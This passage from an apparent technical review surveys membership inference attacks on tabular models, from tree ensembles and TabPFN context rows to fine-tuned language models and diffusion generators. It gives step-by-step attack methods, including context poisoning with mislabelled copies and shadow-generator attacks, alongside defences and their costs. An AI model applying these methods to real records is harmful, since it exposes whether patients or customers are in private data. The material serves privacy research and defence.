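Preen and Smith then used one table, of 1,776 intensive-care patients, to write simple rules for predicting which settings would fall in the riskiest fifth. On the other five tables, the rules were right about 91% of the time for decision trees, 95% for random forests and 94% for XGBoost. Calling every setting safe would have been right 80% of the time, so the rules are useful but less impressive than they first sound. Among the combinations they marked as risky:

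- decision trees at least 10 levels deep that allow leaves of five records or fewer and will split groups of ten or fewer;
- random forests of 50 or more trees, at least 5 levels deep, that consider only some of the features at each split;
- XGBoost models with 15 or more trees, at least 5 levels deep, and a minimum child weight of 1 or 2.

The usual defaults of these programs fall within the risky range. XGBoost, for example, defaults to 100 trees, a maximum depth of 6 and a minimum child weight of 1. Someone who trains a tree model on patient records with the default settings will therefore probably get one of the leakier versions.

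Avoiding the risky settings reduced test performance only slightly. For random forests on one of the medical tables, leaving them out lowered the best achievable test AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. For single decision trees, the most accurate setting was outside the risky group on five of the six tables, and on the sixth, avoiding that group lowered test performance by 0.0011. Across XGBoost settings, the attack's AUC was strongly correlated with training accuracy (τ = 0.83) and the generalization gap (0.80), but only weakly with test accuracy (0.27). Adding trees and depth mostly improved the fit to the training records rather than the predictions for new ones.

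These findings concern average leakage. At the low false-positive rates that matter most to an attacker, Preen and Smith found that LiRA's results were hardly ever distinguishable from guessing. Of about 73,600 combinations, only 451 gave a statistically significant result at one rate and 97 at the other, although testing that many at the 95% level could produce over 3,000 by chance. Most of the tables are too small for such tests. The liver table, for example, has only 583 patients, divided three ways. The rules can be used to rank settings, but they can't show whether an attacker could reliably identify anyone.

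The paper is aimed at secure research facilities, where staff check results before researchers take them out. For those staff, Preen and Smith propose a second check that needs no attack. It borrows three tests that statisticians use before they publish tables:

- The training records should outnumber the model's parameters by a margin, typically at least ten.
- Every output should apply to at least a minimum number of people, as every cell of a published table should.
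- No class should have a probability near zero, because that would reveal that nobody in a group belonged to it.

Models that failed the combined check nearly always showed some leakage under LiRA, but so did many that passed. Staff could therefore use the check to reject a model quickly, but not to approve one.

### Width, depth and activation in neural networks

No team here varied a neural network's width, depth or activation function (the rule that turns each unit's input into its output) while holding the table and everything else fixed. Preen and Smith leave neural networks to future work. They cite Tan and colleagues, who found that adding parameters generally improves a network's predictions but also makes its training data easier to infer, and that regularization can limit the harm.

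Shokri and colleagues used networks of several sizes, but on different tables or in different tests. Their hospital network had 1,000 hidden units and over six million weights for 10,000 stays, while the purchase network in the same tests had 256 units and about 180,000 weights. The attack was less precise on the larger hospital network, so the number of weights alone does not determine the leakage. The tables and training recipes also differed, so comparing the two networks does not show the effect of width.

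The best evidence on how network size affects the risk comes from photographs. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10, including convolutional networks and wide residual networks, which are deep image networks with extra units in each layer. They note that networks with more parameters can leak more. The same may hold for tables, but convolutional networks detect local patterns in neighbouring pixels, and the columns of a purchase table have no such order.

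None of these experiments covers transformers built for tables, some of which arrive already trained on other tables.

Developers also have fewer model families to choose from for photographs. If the attack on Truex's CIFAR-10 tree worked like the gap attack, the tree classified only about 19% of new photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10%. Developers who want an accurate image classifier use a convolutional network or something more elaborate, usually trained with augmentation. Their main choices are the size of the network, the strength of the augmentation and whether to start from a pre-trained model. For a table, they can also switch to a different family, often with little loss of accuracy. Tree programs can train each tree on a random share of the rows and columns, a rough equivalent of augmentation, so that each record influences fewer trees.

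### When the attacker guesses the wrong model

An attacker who does not know the target model's type may train shadow models of a different type. Truex and colleagues tested the effect of this by trying every combination of target, shadow model and attack classifier types. In five of their seven datasets, the most accurate attack used shadow models of a different type from the target. They concluded that an attacker does not need to know the target's type.

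However, no mismatch beat using the target's own type throughout by more than 0.16 points on any dataset, and some mismatches did much worse. Against a decision tree trained on Purchases-20, the attack's accuracy ranged from 66% to 89% across combinations, and was lowest with naive Bayes shadow models. Against logistic regression on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61% to 68% with logistic regression shadow models but 50% to 54% with decision tree shadow models. This is probably because a fully grown tree's confidences are nearly all 0 or 1, so an attack classifier trained on them doesn't learn to interpret the intermediate values that logistic regression produces.

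On CIFAR-10, Zarifzadeh and colleagues used a wide residual network as the target throughout and varied the architecture of two shadow models. All the attacks, including LiRA and RMIA, worked best when the shadow models' architecture was similar to the target's. RMIA was more robust to a mismatch, and its lead in AUC over the other attacks grew by up to 3 points.

Training the shadow models on the wrong data also weakened the attacks. With four shadow models trained on CINIC-10 instead of CIFAR-10, offline RMIA's AUC fell from 71.0% to 66.8%, but the share of members it caught at a false-positive rate of 0.01% fell from 2.9% to 0.2%. Offline LiRA's share fell from 1.0% to 0.03%. The tests of mismatched shadow models on tabular data report only accuracy or AUC, so they could miss most of the drop in the attack's performance.

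Pêra and colleagues tried every pairing of their six classifier families as target and shadow models, and reported that attacks often worked better when the two differed. They tested this only on the cirrhosis table, which has 417 patients. Their split leaves about 50 non-members for testing, so the AUC of an attack that only guessed would typically land 5 or 6 points from 50%. Most of the differences between shadow models are no larger than that.

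The comparison also favours mismatches by design, because only one of the six shadow types matches each target. If all six were equally good, a mismatched type would be best five times out of six. The matching type was best in nine of the 36 combinations of target and attack, slightly more than the six expected by chance. Random forests may be an exception, as they were the best shadow models in 15 of the 24 tests with LiRA and RMIA. Pêra and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the forests' probabilities. But all 24 tests use the same few patients, so the result needs repeating on a larger table.

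### The cost of tuning and pruning

To test defences, Pêra and colleagues chose settings for each classifier family from a finer and more cautious list. Trees could have at most 8 levels instead of 10, and each leaf needed at least 3 to 9 records instead of 1 or 2. XGBoost learned more slowly, stopped early and trained each tree on 30% or 60% of the rows and columns. The network also trained more slowly and used 50% dropout. The table shows averages over the nine data tables, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

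| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 26.8 points | 14.2 points | 72.1% | 71.3% |
| Random forest | 22.4 points | 13.5 points | 69.3% | 67.4% |
| Decision tree | 19.9 points | 9.2 points | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Neural network | 14.3 points | 4.6 points | 72.5% | 67.2% |
| Logistic regression | 11.5 points | 9.6 points | 72.0% | 72.7% |
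| Naive Bayes | 7.4 points | 6.9 points | 62.1% | 62.4% |

Tuning roughly halved the gap between training and test accuracy for XGBoost and decision trees, with almost no loss of test accuracy. On the Covid table, XGBoost's training accuracy fell from 99.7% to 76.0% while its test accuracy stayed at 68.9%, so the closer fit to the training patients had not improved its predictions for new ones. On the student performance table, the tuned decision tree classified 58% of new students correctly, up from 41% before tuning.

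Some losses in accuracy don't show in the averages. The random forest's accuracy on new shoppers in Purchases-20 fell from 61.1% to 53.5%, probably because shallower trees split on even fewer products. The network lost over 8 points on the lifestyle table but none on Purchases-20, where it had more training records and a clearer task. This is consistent with the results on Purchase-100, where dropout and extra weight decay cut leakage sharply and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

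Tuning affected the attacks less than it affected the gap. LiRA and RMIA became slightly less successful, mainly against random forests and XGBoost, and the shadow-model classifiers moved closer to random guessing. These attacks had done poorly even before tuning, so their success could not fall much further. A stronger attack would give a better idea of how much protection tuning provides.

Pêra and colleagues also tested pruning, which grows a tree and then removes the branches that do least to improve its fit. They used cost-complexity pruning, which looks for the smaller tree that minimizes

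training error + α × number of leaves

where a larger α removes more branches. A branch that exists only to classify one unusual patient improves the training error very little, so it is among the first to go. Pruning lowered the attacks' success considerably, but it also lowered the tree's accuracy. The owner of a table could use α to trade one against the other, but single trees were already the least accurate of the six families on average, and logistic regression predicted better with a smaller gap.

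## Models that read or generate tables

In the experiments so far, a developer trained a classifier on private records, and a member was a record in that training set. Some newer systems instead read private rows only when making a prediction, train on them as text, or generate artificial rows that resemble them. Membership means something different in each case, and the same percentage can describe very different risks.

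### Private rows in the context

TabPFN is a neural network trained on artificial prediction tasks. To use it, a hospital supplies a block of its labelled rows, called the context, along with a new patient's row, and the model returns a probability for each class. The model's parameters don't change, so a member is a row in the context, and the hospital can remove a patient by leaving her row out next time.

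While her row is in the context, however, it can affect every prediction. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the predictions reveal to four kinds of attacker, who differ in whether they see probabilities or only the predicted label, and in whether they can add rows to the context. All four attacks use LiRA's comparison with shadow models, but each shadow model is the same network with a different random context, so the attacker doesn't need to train any.

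An attacker who sees only labels tests how often the prediction stays the same under slight noise, and one who sees probabilities runs ordinary LiRA. Attackers who can add rows have stronger options. The Brainwash attack keeps adding copies of the record with a wrong label until the prediction changes, which takes more copies if the real row is already in the context. The poisoning attack adds 20 mislabelled copies and then runs LiRA.

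| What the model returns | Can the attacker add rows? | Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | No | Noisy copies | 55% | 1.4% |
| Probabilities | No | LiRA | 73% | 9.9% |
| Label only | Yes | Brainwash | 81% | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | Yes | LiRA with poisoning | 96% | 75.4% |

An insurer could not normally add rows to a hospital's context. The last two attacks are more plausible against a service that automatically adds its users' submissions to its context.

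The figures are averages over five small tables, and the results vary widely between tables. The paper gives two averages for LiRA without poisoning, 9.9% and 17.3%, and does not explain the discrepancy. The higher average matches the results listed for each table. Most of it comes from Vehicle, a table with several classes, where LiRA caught 64.3% of members. The average for the other four tables is 5.6%.

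The table of blood donors was the hardest to attack. Even with poisoning, LiRA identified 15.0% of its members, compared with at least 67% on each of the other tables. The blood donor table has only four feature columns, so many donors probably have the same values as someone else, which protects them, as the theory of discrete data predicts.

Larger tables also leaked membership information. Without poisoning, LiRA identified 10.4% of members on a table of 38,474 electricity records, 8.6% on 45,211 bank-marketing records and 3.8% on Adult. On Madelon, an artificial table with 500 columns but only 2,600 rows, it identified 33.0%. A simple loss threshold identified far fewer members than LiRA on the small tables (2.6% against 9.9%).

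Ordinary language models can also read a table in a prompt. On a table of German credit applicants, Brainwash reached an AUC of 74% against Gemini and 73% against OLMo, compared with 88% against TabPFN. This is only one table, but it suggests that the leak comes from putting private rows in the context and is not specific to TabPFN.

### Replacing the context with artificial rows

The TabPATE defence replaces the private context with artificial rows. The hospital splits its records into separate groups and uses each group as the context for one copy of the model. It then generates unlabelled rows, using little more than the range of values in each column, and the copies vote on a label for each row. The method adds random noise to the vote counts and drops rows on which the copies do not agree enough. The remaining labelled rows become the new context. Each patient's record is in only one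 group, so it can change at most one vote on each row, and the noise hides that change.

This gives a differential privacy guarantee, whose strength depends on ε. On five two-class tables, TabPFN's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across classes) was 76.7% without the defence, 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1, where guessing would get 50%. Wahdany and colleagues attacked the defended model with LiRA on the credit table, and the attack did little better than guessing at either value of ε.

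The formal guarantee at ε = 10 is much weaker than that test suggests. Differential privacy limits an attack's TPR to roughly e^ε times its FPR. At an FPR of 1%, the limit is about 2.7% for ε = 1, but for ε = 10 the multiplier is about 22,000, so there is effectively no limit. The evidence that the more accurate setting, ε = 10, protects privacy therefore comes from one attack on one table.

The loss in accuracy also varies. On Adult, the defended model scored 77.5% at ε = 10, compared with 78.1% without the defence. On Madelon, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 52.9%, probably because made-up rows rarely resemble real ones when a table has 500 columns.

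### Language models trained on written-out tables

A company can also fine-tune a language model on its tables, which means continuing an existing model's training on them. *Tab-MIA* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing whether the model then reveals which tables it trained on. Three of its five collections consist of Wikipedia tables, and the other two are Adult and California Housing, a table of neighbourhoods. A language model can process a limited amount of text at once, so the team cut the two long tables into blocks of 20 rows. A member is one block or one whole Wikipedia table.

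The team fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using half of each collection as members. It ran three attacks that need no shadow models. The first uses the model's average loss on the text. Min-K uses only the least likely fifth of the tokens, the pieces of words and numbers that a language model processes. Min-K++ does the same after adjusting each token's probability to make tokens more comparable. The table gives Min-K++'s AUC against Mistral 7B after one, two and three passes over the training data.

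| Collection | One member | Number of items | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | Wikipedia table | 1,290 | 69.7% | 88.4% | 97.7% |
| WikiSQL | Wikipedia table | 17,900 | 67.5% | 80.0% | 87.8% |
| TabFact | Wikipedia table | 13,100 | 68.5% | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Adult | 20 people | 2,440 | 54.6% | 58.9% | 71.5% |
| California Housing | 20 neighbourhoods | 1,030 | 57.8% | 70.3% | 86.8% |

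Every extra pass made the attack more accurate on all five collections and against all four models. On WikiSQL, at a false positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 14.1% of members after the first pass and 42.9% after the third. The two larger models usually leaked more than the two smaller ones, though the models also differ in design and earlier training.

The six text formats differ in how much text they add to the values. Line-Separated gives the column names once and then the values, separated by commas. Markdown also gives the column names once but puts vertical bars around the values. An age of 71 appears as "Age: 71" in Key-Value Pair and "Age is 71." in Key-is-Value. JSON puts each column name in quotation marks before its value, and HTML wraps every value in tags. The next table shows AUCs against Mistral 7B after three passes.

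| Format | California Housing, loss | California Housing, Min-K++ | WikiTableQuestions, loss | WikiTableQuestions, Min-K++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-Separated | 69.7% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 97.7% |
| Key-Value Pair | 72.4% | 92.6% | 85.0% | 94.9% |
| Markdown | 65.6% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 94.2% |
| Key-is-Value | 63.7% | 74.9% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| HTML | 61.7% | 50.6% | 82.8% | 92.9% |
| JSON | 61.4% | 54.5% | 79.4% | 82.7% |

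German and colleagues think that HTML and JSON spread the model's learning over tags and punctuation that carry no information, while plainer formats concentrate it on the values. They suggest that developers may reduce the risk by training on JSON or HTML, though the evidence for this is mixed. On California Housing, Min-K++ did no better than guessing on HTML, but the simple loss attack still reached 61.7%, so part of the apparent safety comes from Min-K++ working poorly on that format. An attacker could also score only the values and skip the tags, which the team did not try.

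The attacker does not need to know which format the model was fine-tuned on. The team fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on TabFact in each of six formats and attacked each version using all six. The AUC was between 82% and 87% when the formats matched, and between 62% and 82% when they differed.

The team also tested whether the models had memorized WikiTableQuestions before any fine-tuning, since their training data probably included Wikipedia. The AUCs ranged from 58% to 72%. This is weak evidence of memorization, because the non-members were tables written by another language model, GPT-4o mini, and the attack may only have separated real tables from artificial ones.

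### How a generator makes rows

A hospital that cannot share its records may train a generator on them and publish artificial rows instead. Many recent generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to a real row, and the network learns to estimate that noise. In the standard version for numbers, the noisy value is

x_noisy = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

where ε is random noise from a bell curve and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. Suppose a patient's age, rescaled so that the average is 0, is 1.2, and a is 0.64. If ε is −0.5, the network receives 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, along with the patient's other noisy values, and should answer −0.5. Its loss is the squared error of that answer. To make a new row, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

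Categories are harder than numbers, because no value lies halfway between a surgical ward and a maternity ward. TabDiff adds bell-curve noise only to the numerical columns. In the categorical columns, it hides some entries and trains the network to fill them in. The version of TabDDPM tested in the comparison below uses bell-curve noise for all columns, which requires writing categories as numbers. TabSyn first trains an encoder that compresses each row, whatever its column types, into a list of numbers. It then runs diffusion on those lists and decodes the results into rows.

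### Attacking from the artificial rows

An outsider usually sees only the published table and cannot query the generator. *MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack for this situation. The attack assumes that if the generator memorized a record, its artificial rows make that record's values easier to predict. For example, if a patient stayed 19 days after a routine operation and the generator memorized her record, the published table may contain similar patients with equally long stays.

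1. The attacker trains shadow generators on real data like the hospital's, and each produces an artificial table.
2. For every column of each artificial table, she trains a model to predict that column from the others.
3. She takes real records whose membership she knows, hides one value at a time, and notes how well the models predict it. For a number she can use the size of the error, and for a category whether the guess was right.
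4. She trains an attack classifier to tell members from non-members by these errors, together with the actual and predicted values.
5. She trains new prediction models on the hospital's published table, computes the same errors for the woman's record, and gives them to the attack classifier.

The attack's first step needs real data from elsewhere, although the paper's conclusion states that the attack needs none. The method also assumes that the attacker knows which type of generator the hospital used. Only the information about the target comes entirely from artificial rows.

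At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack identified 20.4% of members for TabDDPM, 15.0% for TabSyn and 22.0% for ClavaDDPM, a version of TabDDPM for linked tables. The AUCs were 56.2%, 53.8% and 59.9%. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the team tried many combinations of error measures and reported the one that did best on the test data for each generator. In a 2025 competition with hidden test data, the attack identified 20.0% of members and came second in its category. If 1% of the people tested were members, about 2% of those it flagged would be members.

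The competition's winners, Wu and colleagues, instead trained a new diffusion model on the published rows and measured its loss on the candidate record. This caught 24.9% of members for TabDDPM and 22.4% for ClavaDDPM, slightly more than MIA-EPT.

### TabDDPM, TabDiff and TabSyn

An attacker with a copy of the generator can measure its loss directly. Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2026) did this in *FERMI* for three generators on bank transactions (Berka), grocery orders (Instacart) and census records (California). For each candidate, they added 500 samples of noise at each of seven strengths, recorded the losses, and passed them to a classifier trained on the losses of ten shadow generators.

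| Table | FPR | TabDDPM | TabDiff | TabSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | 10% | 38.8% | 25.8% | 13.6% |
| Grocery orders | 10% | 80.6% | 17.8% | 10.8% |
| Census records | 10% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 11.2% |
| Bank transactions | 1% | 26.6% | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Grocery orders | 1% | 63.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Census records | 1% | 45.6% | 20.8% | 1.0% |

TabDDPM leaked the most on all three tables, while attacks on TabSyn did about as well as guessing. The figures at a false positive rate of 1% are rough, because each target had only about a hundred non-members. TabSyn and TabDDPM generated about equally realistic rows, so poor data does not explain TabSyn's low scores.

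Mahyar and colleagues also gave the attacker more context. When the generator trained on rows joined to related tables, such as a transaction joined to its account details, the attack on TabDDPM caught 99.6% of members on the grocery table at an FPR of 10%. Their own attack, FERMI, needs only the single row during the attack. The attacker uses related tables about other people to learn how the losses would look if the rows were joined, which raised the share of members caught on the grocery table from 80.6% to 89.2%. On TabSyn, even attacks with joined rows caught at most 18.4% of members on any table.

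The team suggests that TabSyn's encoder discards details of individual rows before the diffusion model trains on them. That may be right, but the attack measures only the diffusion model's loss. The encoder also trained on the private rows, and nobody has tested how much it reveals about them. *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues, 2026) describes strong attacks on generators like TabSyn as an open problem. MIA-EPT, which doesn't use the loss, scored 15.0% on TabSyn, where guessing gets 10%. TabSyn looks safer than TabDDPM on present evidence, but researchers have less experience attacking it.

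Relying on a single attack is generally risky. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, ran eight attacks on nine generators and 57 datasets, giving the attacker only the synthetic rows and some similar real ones. The attack that most often had the highest AUC did so in only 16.2% of the tests. Combining the attacks' scores gave more consistent results than any single attack.

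### What a data owner can change

Zamanlooy and colleagues varied the training of ClavaDDPM and TabDiff on the bank transactions and on records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. Leakage rose with longer training and larger networks and fell sharply with more training rows, much as it does for classifiers. Between 25,000 and 500,000 training steps on the bank data, attacks on ClavaDDPM kept improving, but one measure of how realistic its rows are stayed between 99.3% and 99.7%.

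Unlike classifiers, generators also require a choice of how many rows to publish. Publishing more rows from the same generator made the attacks that used artificial data more successful. The effect was strongest when ClavaDDPM had trained on few rows and the team published ten times as many.

A common safety check does not detect this leakage. Many data owners measure the share of artificial rows that lie closer to a training row than to a real row not used to train the generator. If the two sets of real rows are the same size, a share near 50% is supposed to mean that the data are safe. Publishing ten times as many rows hardly changes the share, though it gives an attacker far more data. For TabDiff, the share stayed near its ideal value in nearly all the tests, even when the attacks identified many members.

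An owner also can't count on the attacker lacking resources. Against ClavaDDPM, an attacker with the model's parameters lost less than 3 percentage points of TPR at an FPR of 10% by using one shadow generator instead of 20 on the bank data, or one instead of seven on the diabetes data. Replacing half of the columns in the attacker's own data with random values made little difference to the best attack that used only artificial rows. That replacement is a harder test than Truex and colleagues' experiment with noisy shopping records.

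### Scores that compare with those for classifiers

The TabPFN results without added rows are the most comparable to the classifier results, because in both cases a member is a single row, the attack is LiRA, and the papers report AUC. On Adult, LiRA against TabPFN reached an AUC of 57.6% and identified 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. In Pêra and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, online LiRA averaged 50.9% and 1.3% over six types of classifier. TabPFN may therefore leak more than an ordinary classifier, but the two teams used different numbers of rows, and Pêra's attacks were weak. No classifier results are comparable to the TabPFN results with added rows, because none of the classifier attacks described earlier could change the training data.

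The Tab-MIA scores, even those on Adult, are not comparable with scores for single records, because the attacker has evidence from 20 people at once. If each row in a block contributed equally and independently, and scores followed bell curves, an AUC of 71.5% for a block would correspond to about 55% for one person, and the 86.8% on California Housing to about 60% for one neighbourhood. Real rows may not behave this way, so these conversions only show how much block size could matter.

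In attacks on generators, as in attacks on classifiers, a member is one row, so their AUCs can be compared if the reader accounts for the attacker's access. MIA-EPT reached AUCs of 54% to 60% using only a published synthetic table, whereas an attack on a classifier can query the model about the exact record. The attacks in the comparison of TabDDPM, TabDiff and TabSyn had the models' parameters, which is more than most attacks on classifiers use. The generator attacks' TPRs at an FPR of 10% are not comparable with LiRA's scores on purchases and hospital stays, which are measured at an FPR of 0.1%.

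None of these papers used the purchase, location or Texas tables. The grocery table is the closest to the purchase table, but each of its rows describes a single order rather than a shopper's whole year. One customer can have many rows in the grocery and bank tables, and an insurer or employer with her full bank statement could combine the evidence from all her transactions. The scores for single transactions may therefore understate the risk to the customer.
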